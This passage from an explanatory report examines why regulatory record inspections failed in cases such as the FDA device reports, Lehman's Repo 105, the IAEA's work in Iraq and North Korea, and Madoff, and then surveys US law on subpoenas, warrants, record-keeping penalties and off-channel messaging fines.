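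An auditor can find some of this income in the taxpayer's own books. If a plumber's ledger shows $90,000 of sales and his return shows $60,000, the ledger proves that the return is false. If he also took $20,000 in cash that he never recorded, the auditor needs bank deposits, suppliers' invoices or customers' receipts to find it. The IRS rates combine both kinds of misreporting, so they don't show how much an auditor could find from the books alone.

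The rates also rest largely on audits of old returns. When the IRS updated its projections in 2023, it said they were based largely on audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, and the 2022 projections use the same approach. They would not show whether people have become more or less honest since then, and they may miss newer kinds of income. According to the committee's *Primer*, IRS commissioner Charles Rettig thought in 2021 that the total tax gap could be as high as $1 trillion a year if it included cryptocurrency trading, foreign income and some misreported business income. The IRS's projection for 2022, which covers unfiled returns and unpaid bills as well as underreporting, was $696 billion.

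## Cases in which the records told a different story

Researchers can match databases to estimate how much firms leave out of their reports, but this method doesn't show how an omission lasts for years when officials have the right to inspect. Official inquiries into individual failures are more informative about that. The cases below involve makers of medical devices, the investment bank Lehman Brothers, the nuclear programmes of Iraq and North Korea, and Bernard Madoff's investment firm.

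### Device injuries outside the public database

American makers of medical devices must normally send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a separate report each time a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one. The FDA puts these reports in a public database called MAUDE, where doctors and researchers look for signs that a device is dangerous.

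From 1997, the FDA's Alternative Summary Reporting Program let some makers send quarterly summaries of certain events, but not deaths, instead of individual reports. According to the trade news site MedTech Dive, the FDA granted 108 of these exemptions, and the summaries were not included in MAUDE. *FDA Releases 20 Years of Data on Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (Brennan, 2019) quotes the agency as saying the programme was for "specific well-known and well-characterized events". Presumably the FDA expected to learn little from more individual reports of the same events.

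The FDA had the summaries, and its staff could examine the file each maker had to keep on every event. But doctors and patients who searched MAUDE had no way to tell how many events were missing.

In November 2018 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) reported that breast implant makers had used summaries to conceal thousands of apparent injuries. The number passed 350,000 after further FDA disclosures, according to ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports*. "Conceal" is a strong word, since the makers were using an exemption the FDA had given them, but the injuries were still hidden from anyone searching the database.

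In March 2019 Kaiser Health News reported that the FDA had collected 1.1 million reports through the programme since 2016. The FDA replied that its data since 2017 were in MAUDE, except for special spreadsheets on silicone breast implants. RAPS's *FDA to End Alternative Summary Reporting* adds that in the first nine months of 2018 the agency still accepted more than 190,000 injury reports and 45,000 malfunction reports under the programme, a combined total of about 26,000 a month.

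The FDA announced the end of its summary reporting programme for adverse events on 2 May 2019. Medtech Insight's *FDA Quietly Sunsetting Summary Reporting Program For Adverse Events* reported that the announcement appeared in the ninth and tenth paragraphs of a statement about breast implants. On 21 June the FDA revoked the exemptions still held by 13 manufacturers, which covered products such as pacemaker electrodes and implantable defibrillators, and published the programme's old data.

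MedTech Dive and ICIJ both count more than six million reports. RRY Publications' *FDA Digs Up Hidden Adverse Event Data* describes more than 600,000 reports comprising over six million records. Both counts could be right if a typical summary covered about ten events. Neither figure is a count of proven harm, because makers must report an event even when they only suspect the device played a part.

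The FDA still accepts summaries under a narrower scheme, the Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program, which it had started in August 2018. The scheme covers only malfunctions of eligible types of device, so makers must report deaths and serious injuries individually. The summaries also go into MAUDE. If 40 pumps develop the same battery fault in a quarter, the maker can file one report that gives the number as 40, but someone who counts MAUDE entries without reading them will count only one fault.

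### Lehman's loans that it booked as sales

Lehman Brothers published its balance sheet every quarter, and investors paid close attention to its net leverage:

Net leverage = net assets ÷ tangible equity

Tangible equity is roughly the owners' money, excluding assets such as goodwill that a firm can't easily sell. At a net leverage of 16, a fall of about 6 per cent in asset values would wipe out the equity. In mid-2007 investors began pressing investment banks to reduce their leverage. Lehman could have sold assets, but many only at a large loss.

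Instead, Lehman made heavier use of a device that staff called Repo 105. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010), by the lawyer whom the bankruptcy court appointed to investigate Lehman's collapse, describes how it worked. In an ordinary repo, a bank gives securities worth about $102 for $100 in cash and agrees to buy them back a few days later for $100 plus interest. The bank records this as a loan. In a Repo 105, Lehman gave at least $105 of bonds for each $100 in cash, or $108 if it used shares, and recorded the transaction as a sale.

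The larger margin allowed Lehman to claim that it had sold the bonds. Under the accounting standard of the time, a borrower kept control of its securities only if it had nearly enough cash to replace them if the lender failed to return them. With $100 in cash, Lehman couldn't replace $105 of bonds, so it argued that it had given up control.

Suppose a bank has $400 billion of securities, $375 billion of debt and $25 billion of equity. It does $50 billion of Repo 105 deals just before the end of the quarter.

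| $ billion | Securities | Cash | Value of buy-back agreement | Total assets | Recorded debts | Assets ÷ equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deals | 400 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 375 | 16 |
| Exchanges $52.5 billion of securities for $50 billion in cash | 347.5 | 50 | 2.5 | 400 | 375 | 16 |
| Uses the cash to repay other debts, then reports | 347.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 350 | 325 | 14 |
| Borrows $50 billion a few days later and buys the securities back | 400 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 375 | 16 |

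The exchange alone doesn't change the leverage ratio, which falls only when the bank uses the cash to pay off other debts. On reporting day the bank still owes $50 billion to buy back the securities, but its reported debts don't include this. With an ordinary repo, the securities and the new loan would both have been on the balance sheet, and the bank would have reported a ratio of 16.

Valukas calculated what Lehman's net leverage would have been without these deals.

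| End of quarter | Repo 105 deals outstanding | Net leverage reported | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

In its working papers, Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, treated anything that moved net leverage by 0.1 as material. Repo 105 moved it by 1.7 to 1.9.

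The deals made little sense as a way to borrow, because Lehman could have used the same securities to get ordinary repos from mostly the same lenders at lower cost. Near the end of one quarter, a manager asked a colleague for another $2 billion through Repo 105 or real sales and added, "Cost is irrelevant, we need to do it." Lehman had an internal quarter-end limit of $25 billion on such deals, but it used about twice that in each of the first two quarters of 2008.

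All of this was in Lehman's records. Staff entered each deal as an ordinary repo and then added entries by hand to turn it into a sale, so a list of the manual entries would have exposed the practice. But Lehman's directors, the rating agencies and government regulators told Valukas that they had not known about it. Ernst & Young did know, and Valukas found enough evidence to support a negligence claim against it. The public accounts did not reveal the practice, because Lehman stated in the notes that it treated repos as loans.

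Valukas's inquiry followed Lehman's bankruptcy in September 2008. His team collected more than five million documents and took over a year, according to The Economist's *Oh, brother* (2010). Lehman could not find an American law firm that would endorse treating the deals as sales, so it relied on an opinion under English law and routed American securities through its London company. Valukas did not decide whether the deals met the accounting standard, but he argued that Lehman's reports could mislead investors even if the accounting was technically correct. An examiner who only compared the ledger totals with the balance sheet would have found no discrepancy.

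In April 2011 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting standards, removed the test that Lehman had relied on. A firm that agrees to buy back the same securities before they mature must now generally record the deal as a loan, however large the margin. The change doesn't stop banks from reducing their debt at the end of a quarter by actually repaying it for a day.

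### Nuclear activity that states did not declare

For about 20 years, the IAEA's inspections under INFCIRC/153 covered mainly declared material at declared sites. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* stresses that this was a practice, not a legal limit. Inspectors looked for secret production at declared sites, especially research reactors, but not elsewhere in the country.

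The material balance can't reveal uranium that is never entered in it. If a state mines 100 kg of uranium and processes it at a secret plant, the uranium is missing from the opening inventory, the receipts and the closing inventory, and the books of every declared plant can still balance.

Iraq built a large secret weapons programme alongside its inspected research. Parts of it were close to the inspected sites, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's 1995 report to Congress, *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency*. IAEA inspectors discovered the programme in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave them much wider access. Even then they could not depend on Iraq's declaration, which a speaker in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a training series from an American government laboratory, describes as "not the most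 reliable".

North Korea submitted its first report to the IAEA in May 1992. According to the IAEA's fact sheet, the plutonium and nuclear waste the country declared did not match the results of the agency's analysis, which suggested that it had more plutonium than it had reported.

Samples can contradict a report in this way because a laboratory can use them to estimate when plutonium was extracted from used reactor fuel. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, turns into americium-241 at about 5 per cent a year, a rate the operator can't change even if it rewrites its logbooks. Extraction removes the americium, which then starts to build up again, so the amount in a sample indicates the date. If a state claims to have extracted plutonium only once but its samples give three different dates, the claim is probably false.

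The IAEA then asked for more information and for access to two sites that seemed to store nuclear waste, but North Korea refused. The director general used the agency's power to demand a special inspection, and North Korea refused that too. The inspectors had good evidence that the report was incomplete but could not find out how much plutonium was missing.

NTI, a nuclear-risk research organisation, links both cases to the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text the IAEA's board approved in May 1997. Inspectors had learned from Iraq that they needed to know about places outside the declared plants, and from North Korea how much samples could tell them. A state that adopts the Protocol must report on its uranium mines, on research that uses no nuclear material, on every building at its nuclear sites, and on specialised equipment that it makes or exports. Inspectors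 can visit more places and take environmental samples there. They usually give 24 hours' notice, but can give as little as two hours for a building at a site they are already visiting.

The wider reports give inspectors more to compare. If one state reports exporting equipment for handling plutonium and the buyer reports no project that needs it, inspectors have a reason to ask questions.

States can choose whether to adopt the Protocol, and North Korea never did. In 2022, 134 states had both a full safeguards agreement and the Protocol. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 74 of them, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024). For the other 60, and for 46 states without the Protocol, it could reach that conclusion only about declared material. Confirming that a state has declared all its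 material evidently takes much longer than checking the material it declared.

### Madoff's forged trades

Bernard Madoff ran a well-known securities trading firm in New York and also managed money for clients. He told clients he was buying shares and options for them and sent them statements and trade confirmations, but the trades were fictitious. When clients withdrew money, he paid them with other clients' deposits, which made his business a Ponzi scheme.

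Hamilton (2009) notes that the SEC had the power to examine all the books of Madoff's firm, including those of its unregistered advisory business. Between 1992 and 2008, the SEC received six substantial complaints about Madoff. One, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs. In March 2008, a source told the SEC chairman's office that Madoff kept two sets of records. Under the Hepburn Act, a railway that did this would have been committing a crime by that act alone.

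The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, investigated the case, and his office reported the findings in *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009, report 509). His Senate summary, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), lists three examinations and two investigations of Madoff's advisory business. SEC staff did not verify Madoff's trades with an independent third party in any of them, although they came close several times.

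| Date | Outside source | What SEC staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Depository Trust Company (DTC), where brokers hold shares | Obtained DTC's records from Madoff instead of from DTC |
| December 2003 | National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which oversaw brokers | Drafted a request for trading data but never sent it |
| May 2005 | Barclays, a bank that Madoff said handled his trades | Learned that his account showed no recent trades, and did not follow up |
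| May 2006 | DTC | Took testimony in which Madoff gave his DTC account number, but did not check it |
| Investigation that began in 2006 | NASD | Learned that he held no options on a chosen date, and took no further steps |

In 1992 the staff had the right source but got its records through the person they were examining, who could have altered them. The examiners who never sent the 2003 letter said the data would have taken too long to review. Insurance Journal (2009) reports that Madoff thought it was "game over" once he had given his account number, and that he was astonished when nobody checked.

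Consultants for the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) compared Madoff's confirmations with DTC's records for 14 stocks on 26 January 2005. The confirmations showed 35,682,300 shares held for a single client fund, almost 400 times the 90,200 shares that DTC's records showed in his firm's account. Most of those 90,200 shares probably belonged to his trading business.

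The consultants knew what they were looking for, and they chose a good day to check. Madoff claimed that the fund held only Treasury bills on some other days. Brokers can keep these at many institutions in America and abroad, so an examiner who picked one of those days might have learned nothing. DTC's records also would not have covered the trading Madoff claimed to do in Europe. But few European investors traded American shares before New York opened, so his claim to have traded hundreds of thousands of shares there each day should have raised further doubts.

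The SEC's examinations of Madoff probably made his fraud worse. He told hesitant investors about them, and some found this reassuring. An examiner who reads only the records a firm supplies can therefore do harm if outsiders believe the examiner has verified them.

Madoff's fraud ended in December 2008, when he confessed. The consultants made 37 recommendations, and the SEC's examination office accepted them all. They recommended that examiners compare a sample of trades or balances with outside sources whenever an examination involves specific allegations of fraud, and that examiners have direct access to databases such as DTC's. Because the comparison is recommended only when there are specific allegations, a forger nobody has complained about could still pass.

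In December 2009 the SEC also tightened its rule for investment advisers that control their clients' money or securities. Many of them must now have an independent accountant make a surprise check of those assets once a year. Advisers like Madoff, who hold the assets themselves or through a related firm, must use an accountant that is subject to inspection by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board.

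### How the failures differ

| Case | Could an examiner have found it in the organisation's own records? | Evidence outside its control | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device reports | Yes, and the FDA already had the summaries | Not needed | Journalists |
| Lehman | Yes, in the manual entries | The lenders' records | An inquiry after bankruptcy |
| Iraq | Not in the records of declared sites | The secret sites themselves | Inspections after a war |
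| North Korea | Probably not | Samples of plutonium and waste | The IAEA's analysis |
| Madoff | Not in the records he gave examiners | DTC and NASD data | His confession |

Longer retention periods and tamper-proof storage would probably not have changed any of these outcomes. Lehman and the device makers had kept their records. Madoff's forged trades would have been just as false in write-once storage, and Iraq had no reason to show inspectors records of undeclared sites.

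The missing checks varied widely in difficulty. The FDA only had to publish what it already had. Lehman's regulators could have asked for a list of loans that it had booked as sales, or for its balance sheet in the middle of a quarter. Such a request would have taken almost no effort, but an examiner who looks only for false entries wouldn't have thought to make it. Checking Madoff's trades required a letter to DTC and someone to read the reply. Finding a secret nuclear plant is much harder, because an inspector has to search a whole country without knowing whether there is anything to find.

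More legal power would not have helped the regulators in most of these cases. The SEC could already demand Madoff's books and the IAEA could already look beyond declared sites, but neither fully used its authority. The exception was North Korea, where the IAEA did try to use its powers and the state chose to be seen refusing rather than let the inspectors in. A firm might also refuse inspection, or destroy its records, if the penalty were light.

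### Why these cases are a selected sample

These cases can't show how often examinations fail. They are known because each concealment was eventually discovered and was serious enough for someone to pay for a long inquiry. When an examiner notices a false ledger in the first week, the firm usually corrects it or pays a fine, and few people outside the firm hear about it. A concealment that nobody discovers produces no report. Counting famous failures could therefore make examinations look worse or better than they are.

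Hindsight also makes the missed evidence look more obvious than it was. Valukas had a year to look for the causes of a collapse that had already happened, and the consultants who checked Madoff's trades knew that he had invented them. The SEC's examiners did not know this, although they had detailed complaints to guide their search.

The Lehman inquiry suggests that other cases may have escaped notice. By late 2007 Lehman's staff believed it was the only large investment bank still using deals like Repo 105, and one of them wrote that it was "the only one left". Valukas did not check whether other banks had ever used such deals. Any that had used them stopped before anyone examined their ledgers.

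## How courts and agencies enforce the right to examine

Madoff gave the SEC's examiners forged versions of the records they asked for. If a firm instead refuses to hand over its records, American officials usually can't walk in and take them, and the firm may pay no penalty until a judge has ruled against it.

### From a request to contempt of court

A demand for records normally goes through five steps:

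1. An official asks the firm for the records, in a letter or during a visit.
2. If the firm refuses, the agency issues an administrative subpoena, a formal order to produce records or testify. The agency signs it without a judge's approval. The IRS calls its version a summons.
3. If the firm still refuses, the agency asks a federal court to enforce the subpoena and gives sworn reasons for wanting the records.
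4. The firm can object at a hearing. If the judge sides with the agency, the court orders the firm to produce the records.
5. A firm that disobeys the court is in contempt. The judge can fine it for each day of delay, or jail the people responsible until they comply.

*United States v. Powell*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1964, shows how long enforcement can take. In March 1963 the IRS summoned the president of the William Penn Laundry to bring the records behind its tax returns for 1958 and 1959. He came but refused to hand them over. The IRS had already examined those returns, and the three-year limit for charging more tax had passed, except in cases of fraud. An agent swore that he suspected the laundry of overstating its expenses, but he wouldn't say why. A district judge allowed the agent one hour with the records, but an appeals court then denied him any access. In November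 1964, 20 months after the summons, the Supreme Court ruled for the IRS and sent the case back to the lower courts.

Some laws punish a refusal before a court finds contempt. In 1950 a company that ignored the Federal Trade Commission's demand for a report owed $100 a day starting 30 days after a notice of default, so two years of refusal cost at most $73,000. Licensing agencies can threaten a heavier penalty. The SEC, for example, can revoke a broker-dealer's registration and put it out of business. The European Commission can fine AI providers that refuse to hand over documents, and it doesn't have to go to court first.

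### What the agency has to show

The U.S. Supreme Court set out the usual test for an agency's demand for information from a company in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The agency must have authority to make the inquiry, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had ordered 20 salt producers and their trade association to stop certain pricing practices, and had accepted the producers' reports that they had done so. More than four years later, it demanded new reports with a complete statement of each producer's prices since January 1944. Morton Salt and International Salt replied in general terms that they had complied as already reported, doubted that the FTC had the power to require further reports, and declined to give the details. Under the FTC's published rules, a bare statement of compliance was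 not acceptable, because the FTC needed enough facts to judge compliance for itself. The Court conceded that the FTC had no evidence of a violation, only a suspicion or perhaps a curiosity, but upheld the demand.

For a tax summons, the U.S. Supreme Court listed four things that the IRS must show:

- Its investigation has a legitimate purpose.
- The records may be relevant to that purpose.
- It does not already have the information.
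- It has followed the steps in the tax code, such as giving written notice of a second examination.

Neither test requires probable cause, meaning evidence that would make a reasonable person suspect a violation. The Court reasoned that if the IRS needed such evidence, it would have to litigate the question it wanted to investigate. Three justices dissented in the laundry case and would have made the IRS satisfy a judge that it was not reopening a closed year capriciously.

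A firm can still defeat a summons by proving that the agency is abusing the court's process, for example to harass the firm or make it settle a separate dispute. This is hard to prove because the evidence of bad faith is mostly inside the agency. Showing that the agency had mixed motives is not enough. In *Isbrandtsen-Moller Co. v. United States* (1937), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an order that required a steamship company to file a copy or summary of its books, showing each commodity it had carried abroad and the rate it had charged. Because the order had a lawful purpose, it did not matter whether the official who issued it also had another purpose.

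Lower courts have extended these rules to other regulators. In *Interstate Commerce Commission v. R Gould*, the U.S. Court of Appeals cited the salt and laundry rulings for the principle that agencies may inspect records without showing probable cause.

### Records that the law makes people keep

Under the Fifth Amendment, nobody has to give evidence against himself in a criminal case. In *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this privilege does not cover records that the law requires a business to keep for examination. Otherwise, a trader could keep the required books and then refuse to show them. Shapiro sold fruit and vegetables wholesale under wartime price controls, which required him to keep his sales records for examination. In 1944 officials subpoenaed his invoices for September. He handed them over but claimed the privilege, and the government then prosecuted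 him for tie-in sales, in which a dealer makes a customer buy one product to get another.

The Court upheld his conviction five to four. It held that the privilege does not cover records that a valid regulation requires a business to keep. It quoted the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, who reasoned that the duty to keep the books exists before any crime does. The law requires a dealer to record all his sales, but he chooses whether to make an illegal one.

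Justice Felix Frankfurter objected that Congress could now remove constitutional protection from private papers simply by ordering people to keep them. The majority accepted that there were limits but said little about them beyond requiring a sufficient connection between the regulated activity and a public concern.

Twenty years later, the U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Marchetti v. United States* (1968). Federal law made people who accepted bets register every year and pay a $50 tax, and tax offices gave prosecutors lists of those who had paid. Since almost every state banned gambling, registering was close to confessing to a crime. The Court held that the government could not punish gamblers for failing to register if they invoked the privilege against self-incrimination. The Department of Justice's *Civil Resource Manual 154* lists the conditions that must now be met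 for the privilege not to protect required records. The purpose of the record-keeping must be essentially regulatory, the records must be of a kind the business would ordinarily keep, and they must have "public aspects" that make them comparable to public documents.

These limits matter mostly to individuals and sole proprietors. As the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Oklahoma Press* (1946), the privilege does not protect a corporation's records, even when its officers must produce them.

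Filing a summary can also weaken a claim to privacy. In *Couch v. United States* (1973), a taxpayer tried to stop the IRS from obtaining records she had given to her accountant. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her partly because she knew she had to report much of the information in them on her tax returns.

### When officials need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, gives firms more protection when officials want to enter a building than when they ask for copies.

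| Case | What officials wanted | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) | To inspect an Idaho plumbing and electrical business for safety | OSHA needs a warrant if the owner refuses |
| *New York v. Burger* (1987) | To inspect a Brooklyn junkyard and its register of vehicles | No warrant needed in a closely regulated industry, under certain conditions |
| *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) | To read hotel guest registers on demand | The city can't punish a refusal unless the hotel has had a chance to challenge the demand |

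The warrant that *Barlow's* requires is easier to get than a criminal one. OSHA can get it without evidence that the business broke a rule, by showing a judge that it picked the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as the industry's injury rate. A programme of random inspections can therefore continue even if every owner demands a warrant.

Under *Burger*, an agency can inspect without a warrant if it has a substantial interest in regulating the industry, needs surprise inspections to do so, and works under a law that tells owners what to expect and limits when, where and what inspectors can search. In that case, officers asked for the junkyard's register, the owner admitted he didn't have one, and the officers then found stolen vehicles.

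Los Angeles required hotels to keep details of their guests for 90 days and show them to any police officer who asked, and made refusal a crime, according to *SCOTUS decides City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). The Supreme Court struck this down by five votes to four. Little argues in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required* that the decision also narrowed the exception for closely regulated industries. Constitutional Law Reporter's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* lists the four industries that remain in the exception (firearms dealing, liquor sales, mining and junkyards), which do not include AI developers or data centres.

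The hotel needs only a chance to have the demand reviewed, so most demands will never reach a judge. The Court suggested that police could hand over an administrative subpoena on the spot and, if they suspected tampering, guard the register until a hearing. A legislature that wants quick access should probably write a procedure like this into the statute.

The same principle weakens OSHA's deadline of four business hours. In *McLaughlin v. Kings Island* (1988), a federal appeals court held that an Ohio amusement park could refuse to show its injury records until OSHA presented a subpoena or a warrant.

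### Fishing, cost and secrecy

The salt companies called the FTC's demand a "fishing expedition" because the FTC had not accused them of anything. The U.S. Supreme Court was willing to assume they were right. It explained that courts have reason to refuse to hunt for evidence because they decide disputes that others bring. But an agency's job is to find violations, and like a grand jury it may investigate just to make sure nobody is breaking the law.

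The companies also complained that they would have to ship large files and expensive books. But they had never asked the FTC to narrow the order or offered evidence of the cost, and the Court expected them to try that first. One company feared that the FTC could make carmakers file automobiles with their reports, and the Court assured it that the power did not extend nearly that far. The Court did not resolve a more realistic worry, that an agency might let daily penalties accumulate while it avoided a court test.

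Courts and legislatures have reduced the burden of examination in other ways. In *Civil Aeronautics Board v. Hermann* (1957), the U.S. Supreme Court approved an order for documents that came with arrangements to minimize disruption to the business. Since 1921, tax law has allowed only one inspection of a taxpayer's books for each tax year unless the IRS gives written notice that it needs another. The wartime price law let a trader send certified copies instead of bringing the originals.

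On privacy, the Court said that corporations "can claim no equality with individuals". That does not settle what happens to a trade secret once an examiner has seen it. Several laws deal with this:

- Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a firm's confidential information without authority can lose his job and go to prison for up to a year.
- The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information from the public, and has a separate exemption for bank examination reports.
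- Tax law makes leaking a return a crime with a maximum sentence of five years.

The most sensitive material can also stay with the party being inspected. INFCIRC/153 lets a state keep particularly sensitive designs of a nuclear plant on its own premises, as long as IAEA inspectors can come back and study them again. This greatly reduces the risk of a leak, but an inspector who takes no copy may find it hard to prove that a document has changed since the last visit.

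Information that an agency collects can be leaked or stolen. In January 2024 a judge sentenced Charles Littlejohn, an IRS contractor, to the maximum of five years in prison for leaking the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy Americans. In 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, disclosed that intruders had broken into its email and read sensitive information about banks' finances. The threat of prison may deter an employee but does little to stop a foreign hacker. An agency can limit the damage from either by copying less of the information it examines.

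### Penalties for missing and false records

Supporters of the wartime price law warned in Senate hearings that a trader could break it "with impunity and little fear of detection" by not keeping records, or by destroying or falsifying them. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted the warning in Shapiro's case.

The usual penalty for simple neglect is a civil fine. In 2025 OSHA could fine an employer up to $16,550 for an ordinary record-keeping violation and up to $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one.

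Deliberately destroying records can be a federal crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Congress passed section 1519 of the federal criminal code in 2002, after the auditors Arthur Andersen shredded documents about the energy company Enron. The section covers anyone who knowingly destroys, alters, conceals or falsifies a record in order to obstruct a federal investigation or the proper administration of any matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. The investigation need not have started, so a manager who shreds a file to keep it from an examiner he expects next month can be guilty. The section also covers "tangible objects", and in *Yates v. United States* (2015) a fisherman had thrown undersized fish overboard to hide them from an inspector. The Supreme Court held that the section did not cover the fish, because "tangible objects" meant only things that record or preserve information,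 such as a hard drive.

Under deterrence theory, destroying evidence should carry as heavy a penalty as the offence it would prove. The 20-year maximum sentence comes closer to this than the union law does, because it matches the maximum for ordinary wire fraud. But prosecutors have to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt, which is hard when a firm says, perhaps truthfully, that its system deleted old files automatically.

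Courts can also penalize missing records without a prosecution by drawing an adverse inference, which means assuming that the records would have hurt the side that lost them. In federal civil trials, a judge can tell a jury to assume this about lost electronic records only if that side meant to deprive its opponent of them, not if it deleted them carelessly.

Wage law is tougher on employers. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), the Supreme Court held that if an employer hasn't kept proper records of working hours, workers can prove unpaid hours with a reasonable estimate, which the employer then has to disprove. If ten workers credibly testify that they each worked five unpaid hours a week, an employer with no time records will probably owe for all 50. Tax law similarly puts the burden on a business that can't document its deductions. Both rules apply even if nobody can show why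 the records are missing, which makes them more dependable than a criminal penalty.

### A six-month limit on a five-year duty

An agency can lose its power to punish long before the retention period ends. *AKM v. Secretary of Labor* (2012) concerned a Louisiana construction company, Volks Constructors, that had left injuries out of its logs between January 2002 and April 2006. OSHA cited the company in November 2006, but the federal workplace safety law bars citations issued more than six months after a violation occurs. OSHA argued that each omission was a continuing violation because employers have to keep their logs for five years.

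The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed. An employer has seven days to record an injury, and the court held that the violation occurs when this deadline passes. The five-year rule requires the employer to keep the records it has made, but does not renew the duty to make them. An employer that never records an injury therefore cannot be cited for the omission after about six months, while one that records it and throws away the log in the fourth year can still face a fine.

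If the warehouse worker in the invented example breaks his foot on 10 March 2026, his employer must record the injury by 17 March. If it doesn't, OSHA has until about 17 September to issue a citation. The employer's summary report for 2026 is not due until 2 March 2027. By then, OSHA can no longer cite the employer for failing to record any injury that it should have logged before early September. OSHA might still cite the employer for certifying an incorrect summary, since that duty falls due later, but it would again have only six months.

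In December 2016 OSHA issued a rule stating that the duty to record an injury lasts for the whole five years. Congress cancelled it under the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority in both houses overturn a recent regulation, and President Trump signed the resolution on 3 April 2017. The Act also stops OSHA from issuing substantially the same rule again unless Congress passes a law allowing it.

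Tax law handles the same problem better because its three-year limit on charging more tax does not apply to a fraudulent return, so the IRS could still demand the laundry's records. The safety law has no written exception for concealment. A long retention period therefore needs a limitation period at least as long, or one that starts only when the agency discovers the violation.

### Messages that firms did not keep

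The largest penalties for missing records involved text messages. Broker-dealers have to preserve communications about their business, but many bankers and traders discussed business over WhatsApp or personal text messages, which their firms did not archive. Regulators call these messages "off-channel communications".

The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and swaps, began with JPMorgan's securities firm in December 2021 and then pursued most of Wall Street, including Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citigroup and Bank of America. The table lists some of the largest and latest groups of settlements.

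| Date | Regulator | Firms | Combined penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | SEC and CFTC | JPMorgan | $200 million |
| September 2022 | SEC | 16 | $1.1 billion |
| September 2022 | CFTC | 11 | $710 million |
| February 2024 | SEC | 16 | $81 million |
| August 2024 | SEC | 26 | $393 million |
| January 2025 | SEC | 12 | $63 million |

From fiscal year 2022 onward, the SEC brought 95 of these actions and imposed $2.3 billion in penalties, an average of about $24 million per action. These figures come from an April 2026 SEC release, as reported in *After $2.3 Billion in Off-Channel Penalties, Has SEC Enforcement Changed Direction?* by iPlum, which sells message archiving. Financial Planning's *SEC finds little to celebrate in record $18B penalty haul* also puts the total above $2 billion. The CFTC's penalties had passed $1 billion by August 2023.

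The firms in the February 2024 group admitted their failures and agreed to hire independent compliance consultants, according to Akin Gump's *SEC Fines 16 Firms More Than $81 Million for Off-Channel Communications*. In the August 2024 group, three firms that had reported themselves paid $5.5 million, $4.5 million and $1.6 million, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel. Raymond James paid $50 million that year. Carlton Fields' *SEC Penalties for Off-Channel Communications* quotes an SEC enforcement official calling self-reporting "the most significant factor" in setting a penalty. Other factors included the firm's size and the number of people and messages involved.

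The SEC argued that missing records deprive it of evidence in its investigations, according to FX News Group's *SEC fines 26 broker-dealers and investment advisers more than $390M*. It did not have to show that the messages concealed fraud. Supervisors and senior managers had also used unapproved methods, so the firms could hardly blame a few junior staff. Critics thought the penalties were out of proportion to any harm. Two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented from one case in September 2024 because they saw no "achievable path to compliance" for firms, as Milbank's *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2026) recounts. They had a point, since a firm that bans personal messages still can't easily read every employee's phone.

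The last group of settlements came days before the SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler, left office in January 2025, according to the compliance news service GRIP. In its April 2026 release, the SEC under his successor, Paul Atkins, criticised the earlier cases for relying on novel legal theories with little connection to investor harm (Troutman Pepper Locke, a law firm, 2026). On 12 May Atkins called the campaign "exactly how regulators should not act" (The Bond Buyer, *SEC's Atkins criticizes off-channel comms enforcement*, 2026).

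The duty to keep the messages has not changed, and because it runs for years, it can outlast the policy of the officials who enforce it. Milbank reports that one contested charge survived a motion to dismiss. Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* argues that the campaign improved firms' record-keeping, but it is unclear how long the improvement will last now that firms have less reason to expect a large fine.

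### Whether the agency can impose the fine itself

Until 2024 the SEC could bring a fraud case before its own administrative judge and impose a civil penalty without a jury. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) the Supreme Court held that this violated the Seventh Amendment, which preserves the right to a jury in many civil cases. As the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains, the Court reasoned that civil penalties are punishment, which courts with juries have traditionally imposed, and that securities fraud closely resembles common-law fraud.

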